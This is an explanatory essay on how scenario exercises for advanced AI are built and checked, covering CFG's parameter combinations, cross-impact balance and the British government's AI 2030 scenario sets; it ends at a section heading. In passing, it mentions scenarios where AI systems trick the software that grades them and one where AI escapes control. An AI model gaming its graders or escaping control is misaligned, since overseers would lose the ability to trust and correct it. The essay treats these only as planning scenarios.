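# Scenario methods for advanced AI: how futures exercises are built and how their assumptions are tested

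## What a scenario exercise is and what it can be asked to do

Scenario methods are ways of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners describe several courses events could take, follow one course in detail, or give people roles and have them respond as a situation develops. Then they check which of their plans would still work. The methods began in American military planning in the 1950s and spread to oil companies, public policy and climate research. People planning for advanced AI now use them too, largely because they lack the usual alternative, a forecast with a track record.

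Bishop, Hines and Collins counted eight categories of scenario technique and 23 variations in *The current state of scenario development* (2007). The word "scenario" also has several meanings. Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues noted in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) that some people use it for a picture of the world at a future date and others for the chain of events leading there, while many practitioners extend it to predictions with a few assumptions varied.

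### The basic terms

One example question is whether AI research will be automated by 2030, meaning that AI systems will do much of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems.

A *forecast* on this question is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or date that somebody can later score. For example, a forecaster might say there is a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2030 AI systems will do more than half the research work in at least one leading laboratory. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. This forecaster would get 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't, while anyone who answers 50 percent to every question gets 0.25 each time.

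A *scenario* is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, given stated assumptions. In one invented example, coding agents become dependable over projects of several weeks by 2028. Laboratories hand over debugging to them, then the running of experiments. By 2030 a few hundred people supervise work that once took several thousand, and chips stay plentiful throughout. A critic can ask whether these steps follow from one another and whether the assumption about chips is sensible, but can't give the scenario a Brier score, because it contains no probability.

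A *driver* is a factor whose course strongly shapes the future under study, such as the supply of chips or the length of task that an AI agent can finish unaided. A driver becomes a *parameter* once planners define it precisely enough to take one of a few stated values, for instance "the longest software project that an agent completes half the time at the end of 2028: a day, a week or a month". Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, treats a scenario as a combination of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative added. It also notes that a condition one actor has to accept may be something another actor can change. For example, a foreign ministry has to take as given how much research a laboratory hands over to agents, which the laboratory decides for itself.

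*Plausibility* is the judgment that something could happen by a known causal route, regardless of how likely it is. Automation by 2030 is plausible in this sense because AI systems already write code and help design experiments, and people would give more of this work to more dependable systems. Someone who calls it plausible need not disagree with a colleague who gives it a 5 percent chance. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues write that a good scenario in the Oxford school of scenario planning is "plausible, not probable". They acknowledge that bias and ignorance affect such judgments. Fazer, a Finnish food company they describe, had outside experts review its scenario descriptions for that reason.

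### What will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a target

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenario studies by whether the user needs to know what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how to reach a chosen target (normative). All three types apply to automated AI research, and they produce quite different documents.

A predictive study starts from a trend. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a length of nearly five hours for a model that METR evaluated in December 2025, and a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025. At that rate, agents would reach a 40-hour week after three doublings,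 or 21 months, in the autumn of 2027. With a doubling time of four months, they would reach it at the end of 2026. Varying the assumption in this way is called sensitivity testing, and it shows how much the projected date depends on the doubling time. It doesn't show whether agents that complete week-long projects half the time would amount to automated research.

An explorative study would ask what could follow, whatever the date. Sarma and colleagues describe three courses that researchers defend. In one, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. In another, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks inside a laboratory, before the outside world notices much. In the third, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight hold progress back, and a decade or more separates automated research from systems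 far beyond human ability. A government could prepare for each without deciding which is right.

Normative scenario work starts from a target future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it, a method planners call backcasting. For example, an invented target might be that in 2030 AI systems do most AI research and outside evaluators can still examine every major model before release. The evaluators would then need access inside the laboratories by 2029. That would require an agreed measure, by 2028, of how much research the AI systems do, and laboratories would have to start keeping records well before then. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), recommends backcasting as a way to avoid "present bias", the habit of planning forward from current constraints.

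One study can contain more than one type, but Goeminne and Mutombo report in *The field of scenarios* that scenario writers often avoid forecasting probable futures, and that students of probable and possible futures are often at odds with those who focus on preferred ones. Readers can easily mistake an explorative account for a prediction, or a normative one for a promise.

### Kahn, Berger and Wack

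Most histories of scenario methods start with Herman Kahn, who worked for the American military at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them, and adopted the word "scenarios" for these stories. He used the technique most notoriously to suggest that a nuclear war could be won. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and turned to social forecasting and public policy, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, whose subtitle describes it as a framework for "speculation". According to Börjeson and colleagues, Kahn and Wiener would have rejected using "scenario" to mean a prediction.

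Gaston Berger was developing similar methods in France at the same time, at the Centre d'Études Prospectives, which he founded. His approach, *la prospective*, was normative, meaning that it described desirable futures to guide public policy. Backcasting exercises also start from a desirable future.

Pierre Wack brought scenarios into corporate strategy at Royal Dutch Shell from 1971, two years before the oil crisis that made the method famous. Shell used them to change how managers saw the world outside the company before they settled on a strategy. Other large firms followed. In a survey Diffenbach reported in 1983, 68 percent of large organizations used alternative scenarios. By then the techniques had a reputation for being difficult and expensive, because the elaborate versions usually needed a central planning staff.

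### Why planners use scenarios for advanced AI

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) get no such regular feedback. Sarma and colleagues take AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and it had not arrived when they wrote their review in early 2026. Some old predictions had already failed because their dates had passed, but the rest could not yet be scored. The review should be used with some care, because language models drafted most of the text, with human researchers directing and checking it, and it is not a systematic survey of the literature. Its central point holds regardless of who drafted it, since nobody can tell how close a forecaster's date for a one-time event will come until the event happens.

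Past forecasts give little basis for trusting long-range predictions about AI. Older predictions were mostly informal, with vague targets. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Some forecasters do well on short-term questions, which can be checked, but results on AI are modest. Convergence Analysis cites a study of the forecasting site Metaculus in which users only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. In another study it cites, on a different set of AI questions, Metaculus users' yes-or-no predictions had a Brier score of 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Even an excellent score on such questions would be little evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented events decades away. In a long tournament on existential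 risk, experts in the field and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records) argued for months, with incentives to persuade one another, and still did not converge on AI. Nobody has an empirical basis for deciding which group to weight more heavily.

Models based on computing power have the same problem. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, compares the computation available for training with estimates of how much the human brain performs, and its median date for AGI was around 2050. Later analysts put faster trends into such models and got dates around 2030. The estimates of brain computation span orders of magnitude, and according to Sarma and colleagues, no independent researchers have systematically reproduced the influential models or tested them with other assumptions.

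Forecasts also depend on what people are asked to forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116, a gap of 69 years between two questions that sound similar. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. The Metaculus community's date for AGI, which uses a less demanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while researchers who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expected it in the 2050s or later.

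It is hard to say when AI research has been automated, as it is with AGI, though the problem is smaller. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A laboratory could automate most of its research in 2029 without outsiders learning of it until 2031. Asking the staff would not reliably settle the date, because people can misjudge how much AI tools help them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent.

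Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should treat AGI forecasts much as defense planners treat contingencies. A defense ministry plans its response to a war over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on the war's probability, because such a war is plausible, would matter greatly and would demand preparation. Parson (2008) similarly described scenarios in general as a way to support decisions when the uncertainties are hard to analyze formally. GO-Science adds that longer horizons favor scenarios because forecasting models rely on the assumption that the overall system will keep working as it does now, which becomes weaker with every year.

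Convergence Analysis favors scenario planning but raises a good objection to using it without forecasting. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most strategies will work in some and fail in others, so whoever chooses between them must judge which scenarios are likelier. Forecasting can help with that judgment. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. Scenarios let planners start work before they agree on probabilities, but they still have to think about probabilities later.

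### Three formats and what they cost

Scenario work on AI mostly comes in three formats: a set of contrasting scenarios, a single dated narrative such as *AI 2027*, and a role-play exercise. Figures on time and staffing are easiest to find for sets of scenarios. Ramirez and colleagues say useful results ordinarily take six months or more. They describe two companies that cut this to about two months by focusing on a few assumptions already in company strategy and by using language models for research and drafting. One of them, Fazer, still needed 20 senior staff for two days. The other, Unum, a British insurer whose scenarios depended partly on whether AI would displace jobs or create them, held a full-day workshop. These are success stories told by advocates of the method, two of whom work for the companies, so two months is probably optimistic.

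| Format | Question | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of contrasting scenarios | How differently could things turn out, and which plans hold up across the range? | Often three or four short accounts built on different assumptions | About two months to six or more (Ramirez and colleagues); several weeks with 10 to 20 participants, including a test of policies (GO-Science) |
| One dated narrative | By what steps, and how fast, could the present lead to a particular future? | One long account with dates and quantities | Mostly the writers' time for research and modelling; few participants, but every date is one more assumption to defend |
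| Role-play exercise | What would people in these positions do as events develop? | A record of decisions, disputes and gaps in existing plans | Design of the roles and the situation, facilitators, and the participants' time all at once |

A team with less time can use scenarios that others have already written. GO-Science allows one full day, plus preparation, for 4 to 16 people to test a policy against them. But these scenarios may leave out the driver that the policy depends on.

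### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether scenario methods are reliable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

People who call a scenario exercise successful may mean that *the events came true*. Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, call this predictive success and discuss it for the British climate scenarios published between 1991 and 2002. This test suits predictive studies and the claims in a dated narrative that can be checked individually. It suits an explorative set badly, since at most one of several incompatible scenarios can come true. A scenario can also change what happens, because people react to what they read. If an account of secretly automated research led a government to put inspectors into the laboratories, and this prevented the secrecy, the account would have failed as a prediction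 because it was useful. A prediction can also help make itself come true. Gordon Moore said that his observation about the growth of computer chips had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every firm in the industry knew it had to keep up with the curve.

One test of a scenario is internal consistency, meaning that its parts fit together. Börjeson and colleagues identify checking for consistency as one of three tasks in scenario development, along with generating ideas and combining them into wholes. A scenario in which AI systems run millions of experiments in 2030 even though chip production has collapsed needs repair, or at least an explanation. A real contradiction rules a scenario out, because actual events can't contradict each other, but many consistent scenarios never happen.

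They may mean that *the set covered what happened*, with at least one scenario coming close to the actual course of events. Planners who want to avoid surprise care about this more than about any single prediction. Coverage is easy to achieve with broad scenarios. Suppose a set has three scenarios, in which AI systems do less than 10 percent, between 10 and 50 percent, or more than 50 percent of AI research in 2030. One of them is certain to be right, but a planner learns almost nothing from the set. Coverage is impressive when the scenarios are specific and the users had not taken the one that came close seriously.

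Or they may mean that *the users judged better afterwards*. Hulme and Dessai divide this into decision success, whether good decisions followed, and learning success, whether the scenarios engaged people and helped them learn. This was the meaning that mattered for Wack's purpose at Shell, and it is the hardest to establish. A sound decision can end badly through bad luck, and participants may enjoy a workshop and feel wiser without deciding anything differently. GO-Science concedes that it will be hard to prove afterwards that a futures project caused an improvement, since much of the benefit lies in avoiding bad ideas and gently bringing assumptions to the surface. A convincing test would need to compare the users with similar people who faced the same decisions without the scenarios.

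## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

A team that wants several contrasting scenarios usually works through seven steps:

1. Fix the decision that the scenarios will serve and the year they run to.
2. List the drivers that could change that decision.
3. Define the most important drivers as parameters, each with a few stated values.
4. Combine the values.
5. Remove combinations that cannot hold together, or that make no difference to the decision.
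6. Group the remaining combinations into a handful of distinct futures.
7. Write a narrative for each.

The fifth and sixth steps determine which futures users read about. Two groups have published enough about their AI scenarios for outsiders to check some of this work. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. GO-Science wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and published a revised set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026.

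### From a decision to a list of parameters

Ramirez and colleagues advise companies to start from the "ghost scenario", the future that their current strategy already takes for granted. Fazer's strategists interviewed senior managers and found 15 assumptions that they all shared. Unum's strategists reviewed strategy documents, board minutes and a survey of executives, then tested two assumptions, one about AI's effect on jobs and the other about how far the government would intervene in the labor market. Unum sells income protection and other benefits through employers, so both matter directly to its business. Its strategy ran to 2030, but it extended its scenarios to 2040 to encourage broader thinking.

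GO-Science was writing for every government department, so it had no single decision to start from. It left new British policies out of its scenarios so that each department could insert its own and see what changed. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. With new policies excluded, GO-Science therefore deliberately left out any largely benign scenario from its first set. Anyone who took those five scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures would have been too pessimistic.

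For the second step, CFG's staff listed 25 candidate parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. They then cut the list to nine by looking at where each factor sits in a chain of causes. They called a factor "upstream" if it matters mainly because it changes something else on the list, as a chip shortage does by delaying automated research. They called it "downstream" if it mostly follows from the others, as job losses follow from capable agents. The aim was a list of parameters that are as causally independent as possible, so that each one adds variation of its own. Each of the nine is a yes/no question:

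| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
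| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that keeps AI systems to their goals even when humans can no longer judge the work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open weights | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
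| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched very large projects to outpace each other |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced development |

Most of these definitions are clear enough that two people looking at the world in 2029 would usually agree on the answer. The trade-off is that they are coarse, so a research speed-up of 2.9 times counts as no automation.

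Cutting downstream factors can also exclude scenarios that planners need. CFG dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. In 2026 GO-Science instead made labor displacement a separate uncertainty, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. GO-Science notes that laws, costs or organizational habits could limit adoption of even very capable AI, and so lead to fewer job losses. A labor ministry would want to plan for that world, but could not describe it using CFG's nine parameters.

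### Two axes or many parameters

In the simplest version of the fourth step, planners choose two drivers, take two extremes of each, and write one scenario for each corner of the resulting grid. A workshop can do this in a day, and the result is easy to remember. Unum's set was similar. It used two assumptions and had four scenarios, the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

A two-by-two scenario grid can mislead in two ways. First, its axes may depend on each other. Suppose one axis is fast or slow AI progress and the other is plentiful or scarce chips. Scarce chips slow progress, so the combination of fast progress and scarce chips needs a special explanation, such as much more efficient training, and the grid may really contain only three scenarios. Second, the writers must still decide everything that is not on an axis. If they include an arms race in both fast-progress scenarios and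 a policy fails in both, nobody can tell whether speed or rivalry caused the failure.

Morphological analysis handles more drivers by listing every combination of parameter values and removing those that cannot or need not be considered. CFG chose it for this reason and cites Norwegian security planners as an earlier example. Each added parameter multiplies the length of the list. Five yes/no parameters give 32 combinations, nine give 512, and nine with three values each would give 19,683.

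Analysts check pairs and triplets of values rather than judging all 512 descriptions one by one. If two values can't coexist, they can remove every combination that contains both. With yes/no parameters, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the list, and ruling out one triplet removes an eighth. This is efficient, but a reader who sees only the finished scenarios can't tell what the analysts removed or merged, whereas a two-by-two grid shows all four combinations.

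The two methods often produce similar-looking results. CFG's *The future of AI*, which presents the finished scenarios, guides readers through them with two variables: whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control advanced development. CFG's Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios start with the same growth in training compute and follow similar paths in research automation until 2027. Much of the difference after that comes from how governments behave, which neither variable describes.

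### What happened to CFG's 512 combinations

CFG published four rules for removing combinations. Applied one after another, they leave 210:

| Combination removed | CFG's reason | Left of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Less capable systems make alignment less critical | 384 |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated research | Governments would not race without the gains from automated research | 320 |
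| Powerful open weights, no guardrails (as printed) | Worlds with misuse matter more for policy | 240 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | The first two cannot both be true without an agreement | 210 |

The parameters fall into four separate groups, so the total is the product of the combinations left in each. No rule applies to useful agents, which leaves 2 possibilities. Open weights and guardrails have 3 of 4 combinations left. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have 5 of 8 left, including all four with automated research and one without. The front-runner, the American lead and the agreement have 7 of 8 left. The total is therefore 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210.

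CFG then grouped what remained into about ten narratives. The four rules had shortened the list by a factor of 2.4, and the grouping shortened it by a further factor of 21. CFG says its staff looked for qualitatively different states of the world, discussed which ones the set must include, and asked whether changing one more parameter would alter what a scenario implied for policy. Its one example, a race between the United States and China, has an ellipsis in place of the parameter values. CFG also doesn't list which combinations went into which group, so an outsider can't find out whether it left a future out because it thought that future impossible, unimportant or just similar to another one. CFG says it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind, but also that it aimed for no more than ten.

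The four rules are at least specific enough to test, and each has something wrong with it.

The rule about open weights is probably misprinted. CFG explains that it dropped worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist *without* large-scale misuse because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted fewer scenarios, not because it considered those worlds unlikely. But the printed pairing, with open weights set to 1 and guardrails to 0, removes the worlds in which guardrails fail. CFG can't have meant this, because in one of its published endings, "Decentralised mayhem", people strip the safeguards from an open model and criminals use the result for a wave of ransomware attacks. Correcting the pairing leaves the count at 210 but doesn't quite repair the rule, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, not safeguards in open models. Anyone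 deciding whether to restrict open weights also needs to see what the most powerful open models would do if misuse stayed under control, and the intended rule removes those scenarios. CFG's "A bright winter" ending covers some of this ground, since cheap open models do a lot of good in it, but the ones that companies release there are mostly older or smaller.

CFG's rule about the front-runner assumes that the front-runner is American. An American developer that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so the American lead can't be narrow. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is behind and therefore "less than 1 year ahead", so there is no contradiction. The rule still removes every world in which a Chinese developer is far in front and no agreement exists, and a European government might particularly want to examine those worlds. If "narrow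 US lead" instead implies that the United States leads, a Chinese lead counts as "no narrow lead", just as a huge American lead does, and the parameter merges two opposite situations. CFG's explanation of the rule adds to the confusion by describing the narrow lead as an American lead of at least a year.

CFG deleted the combinations that lack both automated research and scalable alignment, on the grounds that alignment matters less when research isn't automated. That is a reason to merge the worlds with and without scalable alignment, rather than delete the ones without it. As a result, in every remaining combination without automated research, developers have found a method for controlling systems beyond human judgment. CFG's own Plateau scenario doesn't fit this description, because progress stalls and companies struggle to stop AI systems from tricking the software that grades them.

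The rule on rivalry is a debatable judgment about plausibility. Governments act on what they expect AI to do, so they could begin an expensive race years before anyone has automated research. In 2026 GO-Science described "arms race" dynamics as already visible, although it may have meant something smaller than the enormous state projects in CFG's definition.

These rules also raise the share of combinations that include automated research, from half of the original 512 to 80 percent (168) of the remaining 210. This increase comes entirely from which combinations CFG chose to remove, so it isn't evidence that automated research is likely.

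### From combinations to narratives

CFG's writers drafted each narrative year by year. Scenarios that began alike share the same text until an event separates them, which makes the turning points easy to find.

CFG also brought in 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding people with direct ties to the AI industry. They included specialists in AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks. CFG borrowed elements of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds after seeing what the others said. It sent out a draft in September 2024, held feedback sessions in November, and continued to gather feedback through written comments and calls until April 2025.

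The first version of Arms Race assumed that competition would lead to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff between cautious powers was also possible, so CFG wrote both as separate endings. After DeepSeek and Alibaba in China released competitive open models, CFG also rewrote an ending of its Take-off scenario so that more developers share in the progress. These changes probably improved the scenarios, but they also mean, as CFG acknowledges, that the finished set didn't come directly from the nine parameters.

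The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate with capable agents. Progress is faster in Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. CFG gave none of the scenarios a probability, but it added estimates to make them easier to compare. For example, the computation used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off, then grows more slowly in both. CFG tells readers to compare the trends and not to rely on any single number.

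CFG acknowledges several limitations. Important events, including DeepSeek's release, came too late for structured outside feedback. The scenarios include little about particular industries or daily life. Some perspectives may be underrepresented among the experts, a few of whom could not take part in the whole process. CFG doesn't claim that other teams could replicate its method.

CFG's experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and CFG used that project's projections as a ceiling for its compute estimates. The two works therefore do not count as independent opinions where they agree.

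### Scoring how conditions affect one another

A rule that two things can't coexist doesn't capture most influences between drivers, which are weaker. A treaty, for example, makes rivalry less likely without ruling it out. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for such influences. Analysts give each event a probability, then estimate how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. The work grows quickly with the number of events, since ten events need 90 of these conditional probabilities and 40 need 1,560.

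The numbers also have to be compatible with one another, which gives analysts a useful check on their experts. Suppose, in an invented example, an expert gives a treaty by 2030 a probability of 0.3 and a serious AI accident in the same period a probability of 0.6. She adds that if the accident happens, the probability of the treaty rises to 0.7. The chance of getting both would then be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is more than the 0.3 she gave to a treaty under any circumstances. In general, with A as the treaty and B as the accident:

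P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) ≤ P(A) / P(B) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Her probability for a treaty given an accident can't exceed 0.5, and it would reach 0.5 only if a treaty never came about without an accident. If she settles on 0.4, her numbers imply a probability of 0.15 for a treaty if there is no accident, because (0.3 − 0.24) / 0.4 = 0.15. If that seems too low to her, she has to change at least one of her other numbers. The check finds contradictions, but an expert whose numbers are consistent may still be wrong about all of them.

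In cross-impact balance, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, analysts score how strongly each value of a parameter promotes or hinders each value of the other parameters, instead of assigning probabilities. They base the scores on published research, expert opinion or what the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls "experienced estimation". They keep a combination of values only if, for every parameter, the chosen value gets at least as much support from the rest of the combination as any alternative would. ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart research center that developed the method, lists energy, climate and sustainability as typical fields of application.

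The following invented example has three parameters: AI progress is fast or slow, rivalry between governments is high or low, and a treaty exists or doesn't. A positive score below means a push towards the value at the top of the column, and the opposite value gets the same score with the sign reversed.

| If this holds | Fast progress | High rivalry | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
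| Slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| High rivalry | +2 | | −2 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | | +2 |
| Treaty | −2 | −2 | |
| No treaty | +1 | +1 | |

Take fast progress, high rivalry and no treaty. High rivalry pushes towards fast progress by 2 and the lack of a treaty adds 1, a total of +3, so fast progress has support. High rivalry gets +2 from fast progress and +1 from the lack of a treaty, so it has support too. A treaty gets +1 from fast progress but −2 from high rivalry. The total of −1 favors no treaty, which is what the combination contains, so it survives. The same sums for all eight combinations give:

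| Combination | Progress | Rivalry | Treaty | Values that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, treaty | 0 | 0 | −1 | Treaty |
| Fast, high, no treaty | +3 | +3 | −1 | None |
| Fast, low, treaty | −3 | 0 | +3 | Fast progress |
| Fast, low, no treaty | 0 | +3 | +3 | Low rivalry and no treaty |
| Slow, high, treaty | 0 | −3 | −3 | High rivalry and treaty |
| Slow, high, no treaty | +3 | 0 | −3 | Slow progress |
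| Slow, low, treaty | −3 | −3 | +1 | None |
| Slow, low, no treaty | 0 | 0 | +1 | No treaty |

The only two combinations left are fast progress with high rivalry and no treaty, and slow progress with low rivalry and a treaty. A team that checked only pairs of values might have kept all eight combinations, since no two values from different factors strictly exclude each other.

The result depends heavily on a few judgments. Suppose a second expert thinks that governments with little rivalry see no need for a treaty, and lowers the score for low rivalry's effect on a treaty from +2 to 0. In the slow and calm world, the total for a treaty then falls from +1 to −1. The combination with a treaty drops out and is replaced by one with slow progress, low rivalry and no treaty. The new combination qualifies only on ties, because its totals for progress and rivalry are both zero. Had the expert chosen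 +1 instead, both versions would qualify. One score out of twelve therefore determines whether the planners write about a treaty at all. A team that uses this method should vary its doubtful scores and report which scenarios appear or drop out.

A combination that fails can still exist for a while, and for some decisions that unstable period matters most. In the example, a treaty signed during a fast race would come under pressure and might collapse, but a ministry could spend three years having to work with it. The scores also leave out anything that isn't a parameter. CFG's Diplomacy scenario includes a major AI incident that slows the growth of training, and an analyst would have to add the incident as a parameter to include its effects in the sums.

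Cross-impact balance would need 144 scores for CFG's nine parameters, one for each of the 18 values paired with each of the eight other parameters. A computer could then instantly check all 512 combinations for consistency. Many of the scores would be debatable, but critics could change the ones they disagreed with and see how the results changed, which they can't do with CFG's grouping. Anyone using the method would still need to choose among the consistent combinations, and some researchers recommend choosing the ones that differ most from one another.

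The best evidence that this is worth the effort comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a widely used set of emissions scenarios based on four main storylines. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the storylines with cross-impact balance and found that they varied widely in internal consistency. The set also had too few storylines in which the world develops in a highly carbon-intensive way. This is a serious gap for people planning for climate change, and checking the four storylines one at a time would not have revealed it. The finding rests on judgments about how the drivers affect each other, and it doesn't show that the missing futures were the most likely ones.

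### The British government's two sets

GO-Science kept its list short by combining factors first. For its first set of scenarios, it grouped 27 uncertainties into five broad ones and took two extremes of each, which gave 32 combinations. It tested each extreme against every other and was left with 13. Experts then voted, and GO-Science settled on five that it judged diverse and interesting. More than 70 experts contributed to the project and a companion paper on risks. GO-Science and CFG each happened to keep about 41 percent of their combinations, but GO-Science's 13 were few enough to read through and debate, which would be impractical with CFG's 210.

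Once it had chosen five, GO-Science returned to finer scales and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Uncertainty in the first set | Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Disrupts the Workforce | Wild West | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use by people and businesses | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
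| Global cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Publishing the scores lets readers look for gaps. No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so a department could not use this set to test a policy that relies on strong international agreement.

Combining factors early can also exclude some possibilities before the scenarios are counted. At the "higher use" extreme in the first set, AI is part of many daily routines, businesses tell people when they are using it, and the public feels positive about it. The axis therefore has no position for a world in which everyone uses AI but resents it.

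For the 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote the narratives and separated labor displacement from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. Progress in AI capability slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. GO-Science added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It describes an economic boom, many new jobs and mostly secure systems. Like CFG, GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

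The revision also lost a combination found in the first set, where Knife's Edge had the highest score for capability and a 4 for safety. Its successor, Take-Off, scores 1 for safety because GO-Science merged Knife's Edge with a scenario about AI systems that escape control. Take-Off is now the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything. A department that wants to plan for extremely capable AI that is controllable but still puts millions of people out of work will have to write that scenario itself.

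Scores from the two editions aren't comparable, because the scales changed as the technology advanced. A capability score of 1 in the new set still means systems that are far more capable than those of 2026 and write nearly all code by 2030. The Slow Burn narrative gives a score of 3 for access to AI, but the table of changes from the first edition gives 2, a slip like CFG's.

GO-Science describes in words how each uncertainty affects the others. Greater capability tends to reduce security and cooperation, while cooperation tends to improve security. Augmented Growth combines very capable AI with good security and cooperation, so it is consistent only if something outweighs the tendency of capability to reduce both. Readers can't check this with sums like the ones above, because GO-Science doesn't say how strong the effects are and says that some could go either way. A team with a few weeks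 could turn these descriptions into scores and check whether the five scenarios are consistent with them.

### Language models as scenario writers

Much of the work in the last step is writing, which language models do quickly. Ramirez and colleagues describe how Fazer and Unum used them. In 2024, Fazer's planners had a model expand descriptions of 200 to 300 words from a workshop and argue for and against each one. In early 2025, Unum's planners used models to find sources on 15 topics, then read the sources themselves. After their workshop, they had a model write narratives about British life in 2040 and made three-minute AI-generated videos from them. According to the article, the models cut the time to produce these outputs by half at Fazer and by 40 percent at Unum.

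Those percentages are the writers' own estimates, and neither company had a second team do the same job without a model. Both companies judged the results good enough to show to senior management. That is some evidence of quality, but managers who like a narrative may not notice that it contradicts itself.

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* describes how two staff members went further and had a model do most of the work. They first wrote down their organization's goals, the people it deals with and the wider conditions it faces, which took about half the time they had. They then used seven prompts to have the model list changes that could upset their strategy, combine them into four "contrasting, coherent" stories, and suggest questions that each story raised. They call the technique experimental and unproven, and consider the results good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues,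 but not for official publication without a thorough review.

With a prompt like that, the model combines, removes and groups in a single step and leaves no list of combinations to inspect. CFG's grouping is also hard to check, but its parameters and four rules are public. Fluent writing adds to the risk, because a model will readily write a convincing story about fast progress, low rivalry and a treaty, the self-undermining combination from the invented example, and add whatever events the story needs to read smoothly. One of Fazer's prompts asked the model to make a description "more captivating", which doesn't make it more consistent.

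It is safer for people to choose the combinations of parameter values and record why, and for the model to write each narrative from the values they give it. Someone can then check the draft against those values line by line. To compare models with people fairly, both could write narratives from the same values, and readers who didn't know who had written each one could count its contradictions.

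## Borrowing models and rules of thumb from other fields

A combination such as "fast progress, high rivalry, no treaty" sets the conditions of a scenario. To turn it into a year-by-year account, a writer also has to know how quickly one improvement leads to another, what slows progress, and how governments react to each other. Someone writing about a flu pandemic can learn how events might unfold from earlier pandemics. Nobody has watched AI systems take over most AI research, so people who write about it borrow models and rules of thumb from other fields.

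Some scenario exercises borrow a *cross-domain model*, a model made for one field and applied to another, such as an epidemic curve used for technology adoption. Others rely on *system-level heuristics*, rules of thumb about systems in general, such as "look for the slowest step".

### When two fields obey the same law

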